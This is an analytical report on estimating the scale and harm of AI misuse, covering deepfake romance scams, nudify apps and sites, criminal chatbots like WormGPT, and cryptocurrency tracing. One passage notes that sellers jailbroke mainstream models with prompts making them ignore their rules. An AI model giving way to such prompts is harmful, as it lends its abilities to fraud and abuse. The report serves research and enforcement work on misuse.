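# Measuring real-world misuse of AI from payments, billing records and usage logs

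## What is being measured and which records exist

People who use AI tools to defraud, harass or impersonate others often pay for them, and the companies that sell the tools, process the payments or host the software keep records. Researchers, police forces and AI companies use these records to estimate how much misuse occurs and how much harm it causes. Misuse means using an AI tool to do something illegal or abusive to others, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Harm means countable damage to victims, such as lost money or sexual images made of them without consent. Published figures range from a few million dollars for the earnings of a single tool to hundreds of billions for the yearly cost of cybercrime, and much of the gap is due to measuring different things.

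### From the payment to the loss

Haotian AI is a Chinese program that replaces the user's face with someone else's during a live video call. Its makers market it to scammers. *HELLO BOSS*, from the technology news site 404 Media, describes a Microsoft Teams call in which a man with a gaming laptop used the software to wear the reporter's face. A scammer might buy this program, court a few hundred people online, and persuade a handful of them to put money into a fake investment site.

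A tool-side payment is money that an offender pays for an AI tool or service. If a scammer pays by card or through an app store, the payment processor or the store holds a name, an amount and a date. Sellers of scam tools often take cryptocurrency instead. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found makers of scam software advertising on Telegram and accepting payment through systems such as Tron, a blockchain. Anyone can see the amount and time of a transfer on this public ledger, but not who paid or what they bought. Some sales also pass through an escrow service, which holds the money until the buyer is satisfied. In June 2026, American investigators seized a cloud computing account that had helped to run one such service, Huione Guarantee. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group* credits two blockchain-tracing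 firms, Chainalysis and Elliptic, and Google's cybercrime team with supplying information.

The face swap appears to run on the scammer's own laptop. If so, no AI company has a log of its use. A scammer who also drafts love letters with a hosted chatbot does leave vendor telemetry, the logs an AI company keeps of accounts, prompts, outputs and flags. These logs are less informative when access goes through a reseller. C4ADS describes a product called CloudSeven that combines more than 20 American, Chinese and French AI models to monitor the staff of scam operations. Each model's developer would probably see a single business customer.

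The attempts happen on social media and video calls, so the platforms hold account and contact records. A target who loses interest and stops replying rarely reports the attempt and may never learn that the face was fake.

A few people then pay. Money that a victim, bank or platform loses to an offender is a harm-side payment. The victim's bank or cryptocurrency exchange records it immediately, usually as a transfer that the customer authorised, but the police learn of it later. In a 2024 case, an employee of a multinational company in Hong Kong took video calls from people posing as its senior officers, and the company sent HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers before anyone reported it, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

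Many victims never report the fraud, so their memory is the only record that it was a fraud. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites an estimate by a former head of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that the complaints made in 2016 represented only 10% to 12% of American victims. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate there at about 14%.

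Hardly anyone has records of two consecutive steps in this chain. The vendor has records of the sale and the bank has records of the loss. Connecting the two requires either seized records or an assumption about how they are related.

### Four quantities and how they fit together

Four quantities get mixed up in published figures. The first is spending on tools. 404 Media found that this was more than $4 million for Haotian, as quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. The second is the amount of misuse, a count of operations, accounts or attempts. It is often given as a prevalence, the share of users, conversations or people to which something applies. The third is total harm, everything that victims lose to these operations. The fourth is attributable harm, the part of that loss that would not have happened without AI.

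A Hong Kong romance scam illustrates the difference between total harm and the harm AI added. Its members met men on social media, used face swaps to appear as attractive women on video calls, and steered the men to a fake investment platform, according to Protos' *Hong Kong busts crypto scam that used AI deepfakes*. The scheme had run for more than a year, according to RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024). Police arrested 27 people and put the total losses above HK$360 million (about US$46 million). Romance scammers succeeded with stolen photographs long before live face swaps existed, so some of these men would presumably have lost money anyway, but the police total doesn't show how many.

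Two equations link the quantities:

H = N × h

A = H × f

N is the number of operations in a period, h is the average harm per operation, H is the total harm, f is the fraction of H due to AI, and A is the harm attributable to AI. The average harm h can be split into the number of targets, the share of them who lose money, and the average loss.

Several different figures could be reported as the size of a misuse problem. In a hypothetical market, 50 operations each pay $1,000 for a face-swap tool and each approach 2,000 people. Half a percent of those people lose $20,000 each, so every operation has ten victims and does $200,000 of harm. Spending on tools is then $50,000, the amount of misuse is 50 operations or 100,000 attempts, and total harm is $10 million. If 30% of that harm would not have happened without the tool, attributable harm is $3 million.

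Lukosiute and colleagues use the same structure for cybercrime as a whole. They express damages as average cost per incident times the population at risk times the rate of victimisation, summed over types of crime, and arrive at about $500 billion a year with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To get at AI they multiply a baseline by the percentage by which AI raises it: a 20% rise would add $100 billion. That percentage is not f. If AI raises harm by a proportion u over what would have happened without it, then

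f = u / (1 + u)

and a 20% rise makes AI responsible for one sixth of the new total, $100 billion out of $600 billion. Someone who applied the 20% to the $600 billion would get $120 billion and be a fifth too high.

Each record in the chain bears on some of these terms and leaves others open.

| Record | Who holds it | Term it informs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for the tool | Payment processor, app store, blockchain | Spending; N, given a price and the share of buyers who are abusers | Whether the buyer used the tool, and on whom |
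| Vendor telemetry | AI company | N, and attempts per operation | Whether anyone lost anything; tools that run offline |
| Account and contact records | Messaging and social platforms | N, and targets per operation | Whether the offender used AI; losses elsewhere |
| Transfers out | Bank, cryptocurrency exchange | h and H | Whether the transfer was a fraud, and whether AI played a part |
| Complaints and case files | Police, complaint centres | h and H for reported cases | Everyone who did not report |
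| Recollection | Victim, reached by survey | H, and the share of people who lose money | AI that the victim did not notice |

None of the rows gives f. Estimating f requires a comparison with similar operations that did not use AI. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that cybercrime data are too incomplete for an AI-driven rise to show up directly in the totals.

### Three ways the multiplication goes wrong

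Multiplying the best-documented figures can produce an implausibly large estimate of harm. Suppose each customer of Haotian, a face-swap program, had paid a total of $2,000 (an invented price). Earnings of $4 million would then mean 2,000 customers. If each had caused losses of $46 million, as the Hong Kong ring did, the total would be $92 billion. That is nearly half of the roughly $200 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate individuals worldwide lose directly to all cybercrime each year.

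The mistake here is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the visible cases differ from the unseen ones. The Hong Kong ring was announced at a press conference because it was large. Most buyers of scam software presumably make far less, and some make nothing. Published estimates contain the same error on a larger scale. Lukosiute and colleagues describe a 2018 RAND Corporation model that took about 900 cyber incidents with recorded costs, most of them severe enough to attract notice, and applied the share of revenue lost in them to whole industries. The model put the global cost at $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world GDP. RAND was modelling potential exposure, so the figure is wrong only if it is read as money actually lost.

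A confounder is a third factor that affects both AI use and harm, and the obvious one is the size of an operation. For example, a scam compound with 200 workers might buy AI tools and take $20 million a year, while a group of five buys none and takes $500,000. A chart would show much higher revenue where AI spending is higher, because the compound takes 40 times as much. But both operations take $100,000 per worker. On these figures, the tools made no visible difference, and the compound could afford them because it was already large.

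The remaining problem is that many of the products involved are dual-use tools, with both ordinary and abusive uses. 404 Media judged that Haotian was probably built on open-source face-swapping code, which hobbyists and film-makers can also use. Misuse may account for nearly all of the spending on a program marketed to scammers. It surely accounts for a tiny share of the spending on a general chatbot, but an analyst cannot work out that share from revenue alone. Usage logs help, as long as the classifier that flags abuse does not also flag too many innocent users.

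### Criminal revenue, victims' losses and the cost of defence

Even with perfect records, "the cost" of a crime would remain ambiguous. In 2011, a report by the defence contractor Detica for the UK Cabinet Office estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. Many people disbelieved the figure, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics what the evidence would support. They produced *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), whose categories of cost are still the clearest available.

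Criminal revenue is the gross receipts of a crime, before the criminal's expenses. Direct losses are what victims lose or suffer as a result of the crime, including the time they spend resetting accounts. Indirect losses fall on society at large because the crime exists, for instance when people avoid online banking out of fear. Defence costs are what everyone spends on prevention, from spam filters to police. To get the total cost to society, Anderson and colleagues add defence costs to the direct and indirect losses. Criminal revenue is not added because victims' losses already include it. Anderson and colleagues found that criminal revenue is significantly lower than direct losses in practice. They draw a comparison with a thief who strips copper wire from a railway signalling system, earns a handful of cash, and leaves damage that costs tens of thousands to repair.

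Spam is the most striking example given by Anderson and colleagues. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on spam prevention. If the rest of the spam was equally profitable, all spam earned about $8 million, and prevention cost more than 120 times as much. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brings in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio is similar, roughly 100 to 1, but the revenue figure is about 25 times the $8 million. Part of the reason may be that Rao and Reiley count the gross takings of spammers and of the merchants who advertise through them, whereas Anderson and colleagues, in the body of their paper, call the $2.7 million a profit.

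An analyst who valued spam by what spammers earned would therefore miss about 99% of its cost. But the ratio of cost to criminal earnings varies by type of crime, so one can't estimate the cost of a scam tool by multiplying its revenue by a hundred. Anderson and colleagues found that defence and indirect costs far exceed criminal earnings for new computer crimes such as spam and fake antivirus software. For payment card fraud, defence spending was broadly comparable with the losses, and for old frauds such as tax evasion it was much smaller than the sums stolen. Their 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found the same overall pattern. *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (2016), a survey of consumers in six European countries, also found that spending on protection far exceeded victims' losses, but it identified scams as the worst type of crime for losses.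 Lukosiute and colleagues, who include online fraud in full, attribute only about $100 billion of their $500 billion total to defence. A romance scam that uses a face swap is still an old type of fraud, and most of its measurable cost is probably the money that victims hand over.

Anderson and colleagues also count shared infrastructure, such as networks of hijacked computers, separately from the crimes it supports, to avoid double counting. Payments for AI tools should be handled the same way. The scammer's $1,000 for software comes out of money taken from victims, so adding payments for tools to payments by victims counts that $1,000 twice.

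### Harm without any payment

Some misuse leaves no financial trace. In July 2025 Haotian's makers launched a free Telegram bot that swaps faces in still photographs. It already had more than 21,000 members when Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) reported on it. Its use would not appear in payment records. The membership count gives a rough indication of use, although it includes people who are merely curious or inactive.

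A scam leaves at least a victim's transfer to find, but some misuse involves no payment. Someone who uses a free image tool to make a fake nude of a classmate and passes it around neither pays nor receives money, though nudify services, which make such images from ordinary photos, often charge. Many offenders want something other than money. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes "the Com", a loose community of more than a thousand mostly young hackers whose crimes include the sexual extortion of minors and hoax threats. The FBI lists retaliation, ideology, sexual gratification and notoriety among the group's motives. The paper covers cybercrime in general, but these motives don't depend on the tools used.

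Money is a poor measure of such harm, even when money changes hands. Anderson and colleagues quote British Home Office figures from 2005 in which the average robbery involved a loss of £109 and distress valued at £3,048. But they leave distress out of most of their estimates because it is hard to measure, and later work on cybercrime has largely left it out too. For harassment, the equation H = N × h still holds if h counts images made or people depicted. The result is then a number of images or people, and adding it to a dollar total requires putting a dollar value on each one.

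## Estimating what services that sell abuse earn

Most nudify services have paying customers and list their prices. Researchers can't see the services' financial records, so they estimate a service's revenue from its prices and the rough number of people who visit its website. This gives an estimate of payments for using the tools. Estimating how many images were made, or how many people they depict, takes further assumptions, which are weaker than the revenue estimate.

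### Visitors, buyers and prices

The researcher draws up a list of services, estimates the traffic to each, and multiplies by the share of visitors who buy something and by the average amount they pay:

R = V × c × p

R is revenue over some period, V is the number of visitors, c is the conversion rate (the share of visitors who pay) and p is the average payment.

Listing the services is difficult because one business may run several websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online extremism and abuse, covers 181 websites in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Its staff found them in March 2026 through search engines and links in social media posts, and checked each one by hand. They also looked closely at 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that shared an icon file, a sign of a common operator, so there are fewer businesses than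 websites. Patane's 2026 study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, describes 20 Facebook pages whose ads used ten slightly different domain names to send people to websites with identical formats. An analyst who adds up visits to all such domains may count one customer several times.

Disguised services lead to undercounts. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 400 apps and websites that look like innocent tools and show a deepfake interface only after installation. A search for "nudify" would presumably miss most of them.

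Traffic figures usually come from firms such as SimilarWeb, which estimate them from partial data. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue treats these figures as indications of scale, and had none for 21 of the 181 sites it studied. The number of people who click through from the service to a payment provider is a better input when available, because most visitors never reach that step.

The conversion rate then has to apply to the same group of visitors that the traffic figure counts. Suppose a site has a million visitors, of whom 20,000 reach the payment page and 5,000 pay. The conversion rate is 0.5% of all visitors but 25% of those who reach the payment page. Applying the 25% rate to all visitors would overstate revenue by a factor of 50.

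Hardly anyone outside the business knows what share of visitors pay. eWeek's *Scorned Porn*, an old article on pay-to-view pornography sites, quotes industry executives as saying that the share of visitors who became members had fallen from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400. For their 2008 paper *Spamalytics*, Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a spam network, pointed its emails at a fake pharmacy they had set up, and recorded 28 attempted purchases from 10,522 visits, or 1 in 376. Neither business is much like a nudify service, whose customers arrive with a particular photograph in mind and can often try the product free. Still, 1 in 400 to 1 in 100 is a reasonable range to start from.

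The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that subscriptions typically cost $9.99 to $19.99 a month and bundles of credits cost $9.99 to $49.99. An estimate that counts one payment per checkout will be too low for services that depend on renewals, because a subscriber who stays for six months makes six payments but may visit the payment page only once.

These inputs allow a rough calculation for all 181 sites, which together had 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. If 1 in 400 of them paid $9.99, the sites took about $1 million a month, or $12 million a year. If 1 in 100 paid $19.99, they took $8 million a month, or $96 million a year. The eightfold gap comes entirely from the assumed conversion rate and price. Neither estimate accounts for errors in the traffic data or for overlap between sites, since a person who tried three sites probably counts as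 three visitors.

### Indicator's estimate of $2.6 million to $18.4 million

The best-known estimate dates from July 2025. Santiago Lakatos, an investigative researcher, and Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand and gathered data on them from third-party services. According to Wired, they combined subscription prices, estimated conversion rates and the sites' traffic to payment providers. They concluded that 18 of the sites had earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the previous six months.

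Headlines instead reported "up to $36 million a year", though no one had measured a full year. That figure appears to be the top of the six-month range doubled, which gives $36.8 million. Doubling the bottom gives $5.2 million, which is equally well supported. If a single figure is needed, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends) is a sensible choice because the errors here multiply. It gives about $6.9 million for the six months and $14 million for a year. This assumes the true figure is as likely to lie in the upper part of the range as in the lower.

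Even if the estimate is too high for the 18 sites, it could be too low for the industry, because it leaves out the other 67 sites and, as Wired notes, payments made elsewhere, such as on Telegram.

One way to test the range is to calculate what share of visitors would have had to pay. Wired gives the combined traffic of all 85 sites as an average of 18.5 million visitors a month, or 111 million over six months. At an assumed $15 a payment, in the middle of the subscription prices, $2.6 million is about 173,000 payments and $18.4 million is about 1.2 million. Between 1 in 640 and 1 in 90 visitors would then have paid. The true rates for the 18 sites must be higher, because they drew only part of the traffic, so the top of the range looks a little strained, though no part of it is absurd.

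Another test uses the commissions that many nudify sites pay affiliates, who send them customers through tracked links. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found one site that claimed to have paid out more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of revenue. (The match with the bottom of Indicator's range is a coincidence.) If every affiliate got 40%, those sales came to $6.5 million. At 20% they came to $13 million, not counting sales to people who found the site by themselves. One site's lifetime revenue could therefore be comparable to the six-month total for all 18. But the commission figure comes from a page meant to recruit affiliates, so the site had good reason to inflate it, and Patane, who describes what seems to be the same claim, could not verify it.

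Company accounts might be a better source. One of the busiest sites in the institute's survey has a company registered in England, where companies must file accounts, though small ones can leave out most of the detail. The site also has a registration in Belize, and its operators keep the company that collects the money separate from the one that provides the service. The English accounts might therefore show little besides card receipts, or only what remained after a transfer abroad.

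Traffic totals from different studies can't be read as a trend, because the studies covered different numbers of sites. Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 services in 2023, Wired's figure for 2025 was 18.5 million for 85 sites, and the institute's for 2026 was 40.1 million for 181. The 2025 and 2026 figures work out at about 218,000 and 222,000 visitors per site, so the longer list could account for the whole increase between those years. Following the same sites over time is more reliable. Indicator (2025) did this for ten leading sites, which received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. Visits to the main domain of Clothoff, one of the best known, were more than double their earlier monthly average, so individual sites can change far more than the group does.

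Traffic estimates for the ten busiest sites depend on which kinds of site a survey includes. The top ten in the institute's survey had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, or about 54 million a month, five times as many as Indicator's ten had shortly before. The most likely reason is that the institute included face-swap, video and clothes-changing tools that could make sexual images of real people, even where this was not their main purpose. Because these tools have other uses, some of the visits were presumably harmless.

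### From dollars to images and people

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue puts the typical price of a single generation, one image or video produced on request, at $0.10 to $0.50. Dividing Indicator's revenue range by these prices gives the number of generations that customers could have bought in six months:

$2.6 million ÷ $0.50 = 5.2 million

$18.4 million ÷ $0.10 = 184 million

The upper figure is 35 times the lower because the revenue range spans a factor of seven and the price range a factor of five. The price range is unreliable. It dates from 2026, while the revenue range dates from 2025, and prices had been falling. The institute also mentions services that charge "as little as $1 per picture", which would reduce the lower figure to 2.6 million. Other services sell bundles of 500 credits for $9.99, or two cents a credit. If one credit bought one image, the upper figure would be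 920 million.

Free images, which bring in no revenue, push the true number up. Most sites offer between one and five to attract users. If a tenth of 40 million monthly visitors made one free image each, that would add 4 million images a month and 24 million in six months, several times the lower estimate for paid images. People who run the software on their own computers, and so pay no one for each image, add an unknown number more. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes tens of thousands of variants of freely downloadable image models that users have adapted to make sexual images, mostly of women.

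Other adjustments lower the estimate of how many images a service's revenue represents. Some customers never use all their credits, and some subscribers forget to cancel. Others may pay and receive no images. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) describes ads that appear to lead to services that never deliver the promised nudes, which suggests that scammers have started to prey on people looking for nudifiers.

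The number of images also differs from the number of victims, because a customer may make forty pictures of one woman, discard most of them because they look wrong, and then upload two photographs of someone else. If customers made 20 images of each person on average (an invented figure, since no one has published one), 5.2 million to 184 million images would mean 260,000 to 9.2 million people. That total would count some people more than once, because different customers targeted them, and would include some customers who had uploaded their own photographs. A survey that asks people whether anyone has made such images of them gives a closer estimate, although many of the people depicted never find out.

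### Misleading signs at the checkout

Estimates based on payment traffic depend on knowing which payment providers a site uses, and the most obvious evidence of this is often wrong. An automated scan by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue detected the payment company Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 to 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. These detections alone don't show that card companies process much of the trade or could total it from their records.

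But the scan looked for names, logos and scripts, and no one checked whether the sites could take payments through these companies. Of the 27 detections of Stripe, 25 were mentions in a page's content and two were pieces of Stripe's code. Some matches for "Square" may have had nothing to do with payments, because it is also an ordinary word on a site that edits pictures. Other sites may display a familiar logo only to reassure customers.

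The institute's researchers followed the payment process on 28 sites and found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer enters a card number in what looks like a normal card form and in effect buys cryptocurrency, which goes to the nudify service. The bank may then record only a purchase from a cryptocurrency company. Lakatos found a similar arrangement in 2025, when some sites accepted cards through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or via an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. An analyst who counts only clicks to ordinary card processors will miss these sales, but counting all of an intermediary's revenue will include payments from its other customers.

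Cryptocurrency payments are easy to undercount. The institute's scan found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 sites, 20 of which displayed a wallet address. Several payment processors generate a new address for each transaction, and a scan of the website cannot detect these addresses. One site with more than a million visitors a month also used middlemen, called "dealers", who took customers' payments through personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Cash App and forwarded the money. Each sale would look like one person paying another in the app's records. The site advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

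Telegram Stars are even harder to trace. Stars are a currency used inside the messaging app Telegram, and users can buy them through the Apple App Store or Google Play. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many nudify bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple or Google would record a purchase of Stars as spending on Telegram, and only Telegram can see that the customer then gave them to a nudify bot. This revenue is missing both from estimates based on website traffic and from app-store figures for nudify apps.

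### Billions of dollars in the app stores

Figures for apps look firmer, because analytics firms publish estimates of each app's downloads and revenue. The watchdog Tech Transparency Project used one such firm, AppMagic, for three investigations in 2026. The first, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photographs. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. Together they had 705 million downloads and lifetime revenue of $117 million.

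The investigators uploaded computer-generated pictures of women who don't exist and asked each app to remove the women's clothes or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features. If an app had no free features, they sometimes counted it because its home screen advertised templates for showing women in various states of undress. This method tests what an app can do but doesn't measure how many customers used it that way, and the revenue total includes every customer.

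Most of these apps are dual-use tools. One of them, AI Dress Up, lets people see themselves in different outfits and had more than 10 million downloads but just over $100,000 in revenue. When the investigators asked it for a nude, it showed a warning that users could dismiss with a tap, then produced the image. Its developer said this was unintended and released a fix for Android. The investigators give individual revenue figures for only five apps, which together earned about $3.3 million, or 3% of the $117 million total. That total covers each app's whole life, so it may include revenue from years before the app could undress anyone.

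The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* provided the next count, in April. This time the investigators searched each store for seven terms, such as "nudify" and "face swap", and tested the first ten results for each. They counted 18 of the 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of the 49 on Google Play as nudify apps, some because they would put a woman in a bikini or offered suggestive templates. In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) reported far larger totals from searches using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy.

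| Investigation | Apps | Downloads | Lifetime revenue | Revenue per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | $1.8 million |
| April 2026 | up to 38 | 483 million | $122 million | at least $3.2 million |
| October 2026 | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $29 million |

The 32-fold rise in estimated revenue over six months overstates actual growth because the October search was broader. It included general terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and the investigators tested the first 15 results for each term instead of the first ten. These changes brought in some very popular apps, which raised average revenue per app about ninefold. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the tally again included apps that could only add bikini or lingerie images. The number of downloads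 is about two thirds of the world's population, so it can't be the number of people looking for nudify apps.

The October investigation persuasively shows that a 13-year-old can easily get software that makes sexual images of classmates, and for that question it hardly matters what other customers do with the same app. Those other uses become a problem when someone quotes the revenue as the size of the nudify trade. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that the two companies made $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok", the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue from all uses. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion. The Tech Transparency Project left Grok out of the April tally because the app had blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded images.

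A fair estimate would require multiplying each app's revenue by the share that comes from people making sexual images of others. No one has published that share. If it were 1% across the October list, the abusive revenue would be $39 million, and at 10% it would be $390 million. An analyst could set a lower limit by counting only apps with an explicit undressing feature for paying customers, such as Magic AI, whose template "AI remove clothes" came with instructions to upload a photo of a real person. Customer reviews might help estimate the share for other apps, and the developers' own logs would help much more.

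App-store revenue can also understate how much an app is used. Collart, an image and video generator, let Android users make up to four free videos a day if they watched advertisements. Analytics firms' revenue figures generally count purchases but not advertising, so a person could make hundreds of videos this way without adding to the total.

### Counting orders instead of visitors

Research on spam suggests a way to estimate sales without guessing the conversion rate. In their 2011 paper *Show Me the Money*, Kanich and colleagues studied online shops that sold medicines and software through spam. Many such shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers placed two orders some time apart and subtracted the first order number from the second to estimate how many orders came in between. They called this the purchase-pair method.

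Suppose a test order on 1 March gets the number 48,210 and another on 8 March gets 49,610. Customers placed about 1,400 orders that week. Some will have failed because the card was declined or the buyer gave up, so 1,400 is an upper limit on sales. If 60% went through at an average of $15, the shop took $12,600 in the week, or about $655,000 a year. The share of failed orders and the average price are still assumptions, but the number of orders comes from a count.

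The method requires order numbers that go up by one each time. Placing two orders minutes apart is a quick check, because a gap of thousands would mean the numbers are random or the seller skips some. Many modern payment systems use random identifiers, which would rule the method out. If a cryptocurrency intermediary issues the numbers, it may use one sequence for all the shops it serves, and the difference between two numbers would then count orders from all of them.

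Buying from these sites also raises an ethical problem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue made no purchases from nudify sites because it could not justify giving money to the operators it was investigating. It also generated no images, since even pictures without people in them might help to train the models. A purchase-pair study would not need to generate images, and two $10 purchases would add little to a large site's revenue, but an institution might well refuse on principle. Some shops assign an order number as soon as a customer opens the payment page. A researcher could get two numbers from such a shop without paying, but the difference between them would include other customers who left without paying. No one appears to have published a purchase-pair estimate for a nudify service. The method is worth trying on a few of the busiest sites, if only to check whether the conversion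 rates in traffic-based estimates are roughly right.

Sellers sometimes publish evidence of their own earnings. *Measuring eWhoring* (Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues, 2019) estimated the income from a fraud in which offenders use other people's sexual images to pose as them and sell pictures or online encounters. The estimate came from forum posts in which offenders uploaded proof of their earnings. Such posts record payments, which traffic figures do not. But they are a biased sample, because people who earned little have little reason to post proof, and people who sell tutorials on the trade have a reason to fake it. Posts by nudify affiliates would have the same bias.

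### Criminal chatbots

Sellers also offer chatbots for writing phishing emails and malicious code. The main study of their business, the 2024 paper *Malla*, is now out of date. In it, Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University examined 212 malicious services built on language models, found on underground markets and public hosting platforms in 2023. They estimated that WormGPT, one of the most famous, had earned more than $28,000 in two months.

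WormGPT's $28,000 works out to about $14,000 a month. The 18 nudify sites in Indicator's estimate averaged between $24,000 and $170,000 a month each. Haotian, the face-swap program for scammers, has taken in more than $4 million, though over a longer period. At an assumed price of $100 a month, WormGPT's total would represent 280 monthly subscriptions, perhaps from 140 people who each subscribed for two months.

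The low revenue is poor evidence that criminals made little use of AI. Lin and colleagues found that sellers mainly used models without safety restrictions or jailbroke mainstream ones with prompts that made the models ignore their rules. Criminals who could do either themselves did not need WormGPT. They paid an ordinary AI company or paid nothing, so the earnings of criminal chatbots measure the demand for convenience among less skilled buyers.

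More recent evidence consists mostly of advertised prices. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in November 2025 that a product called WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. A customer who buys permanent access pays once but could use the tool for years, so revenue could fall to nothing while misuse continued.

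## Tracing cryptocurrency payments from scammers to AI vendors

When a scammer buys an AI tool and collects victims' money in cryptocurrency, public ledgers show both payments. Analysts can then compare the takings of scams that bought AI tools with those of other scams, which they can't do with website traffic or card records. Chainalysis, a blockchain-tracing firm, reported in January 2026 that scams with visible payments to AI vendors took 4.5 times as much money as the rest. Much of that gap could exist even if the tools had no effect, because large operations take more money and also buy more tools.

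### Grouping addresses into one operation

A blockchain records transfers between addresses, which are strings of characters that anyone can create for free. A scam operation may use hundreds of them, so investigators have to work out which addresses have the same owner before they can add up its revenue.

The oldest way to group Bitcoin addresses by owner is to look for addresses spent together in one payment, which analysts call the co-spend or multi-input heuristic. Suppose someone wants to pay 1 bitcoin and has 0.6 at address A and 0.5 at address B. The payment combines the two amounts, and spending each one requires a secret key for that address, so A and B probably have the same owner. If a later payment combines B with C, then C joins the cluster too. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) applied this heuristic to addresses from known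 frauds. This produced 69 clusters with 1,563 addresses for fake trading platforms, and 147 clusters with 968 addresses for sextortion spam.

The heuristic fails on CoinJoins, transactions in which strangers combine their payments to hide who paid whom. An analyst who overlooks this will merge all the participants' clusters into one. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns of "super-clusters" of people with no real-world connection. The 2023 study removed CoinJoins before clustering.

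Analysts can enlarge a cluster by identifying the change from a payment. In the example above, 0.1 bitcoin is left over, and the wallet normally sends it to a new address that the payer also owns. The change can be hard to tell from the payment. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested rules for this on transactions where the change was already known. A rule based on a technical setting called lock time had a true positive rate of 31% and a false positive rate of 0.3%. Another, based on the number of outputs in a transaction, had rates of 28% and 13%. The 2023 study did not use such rules because a single wrong guess can attach a stranger's whole history to a scam.

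Most purchases of scam tools are made on the Tron blockchain, whose ledger works differently from Bitcoin's. The Chinese-language marketplaces that sell the tools take payment in USDT, a token that tracks the US dollar, mainly on Tron, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. An ordinary Tron transfer has one sending account, so it has no combined inputs or change to examine. Analysts instead look for patterns of behaviour, such as many addresses forwarding money to one collecting wallet. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to link a fake job site to a pig-butchering scam, in which offenders build a relationship with the victim before proposing a fake investment. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint had already concluded that the same people ran both.

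Scams that share a wallet aren't always run by the same group, though. The wallet may belong to a money launderer with several customers, and an analyst at the charity International Justice Mission told Chainalysis that scam compounds often house more than one criminal group. Suppose ten gangs use the same launderer and each takes $320,000, but only one has bought face-swap software. Anyone who mistakes the launderer's wallet for the gangs' own will record one operation that bought AI and took $3.2 million.

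### Finding the vendors and their customers

An analyst needs the vendors' cryptocurrency addresses, which usually come from advertisements, test purchases, seized records or tips. Chainalysis describes a vendor on the marketplace Huione Guarantee who offered "face-changing services" for $200 in cryptocurrency. Several payments to the vendor matched that price, so Chainalysis inferred that the senders were probably buyers and potential scammers. One sender paid on 22 October and received money from a pig-butchering scam on 25 and 31 October.

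Each step is a reasonable guess that could be wrong. A payment of $200 might be for something else the vendor sells. An account that receives scam proceeds might belong to a launderer or a software reseller. Chainalysis takes the short interval as a sign that scammers put the tool to use quickly, but also notes that pig butchering can take months or years before the victim pays, so whoever paid on 25 October probably met the scammer well before the purchase.

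Some AI tools are also easy to misclassify. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), the C4ADS investigation of scam software, examined KT Smart Translation, a program that workers in scam compounds used. It contains four translation services built on language models and a role-play chatbot powered by GPT-4, and customers can pay for it through Tron. An analyst who classed it as translation software would count the scams that bought it among those with no link to AI.

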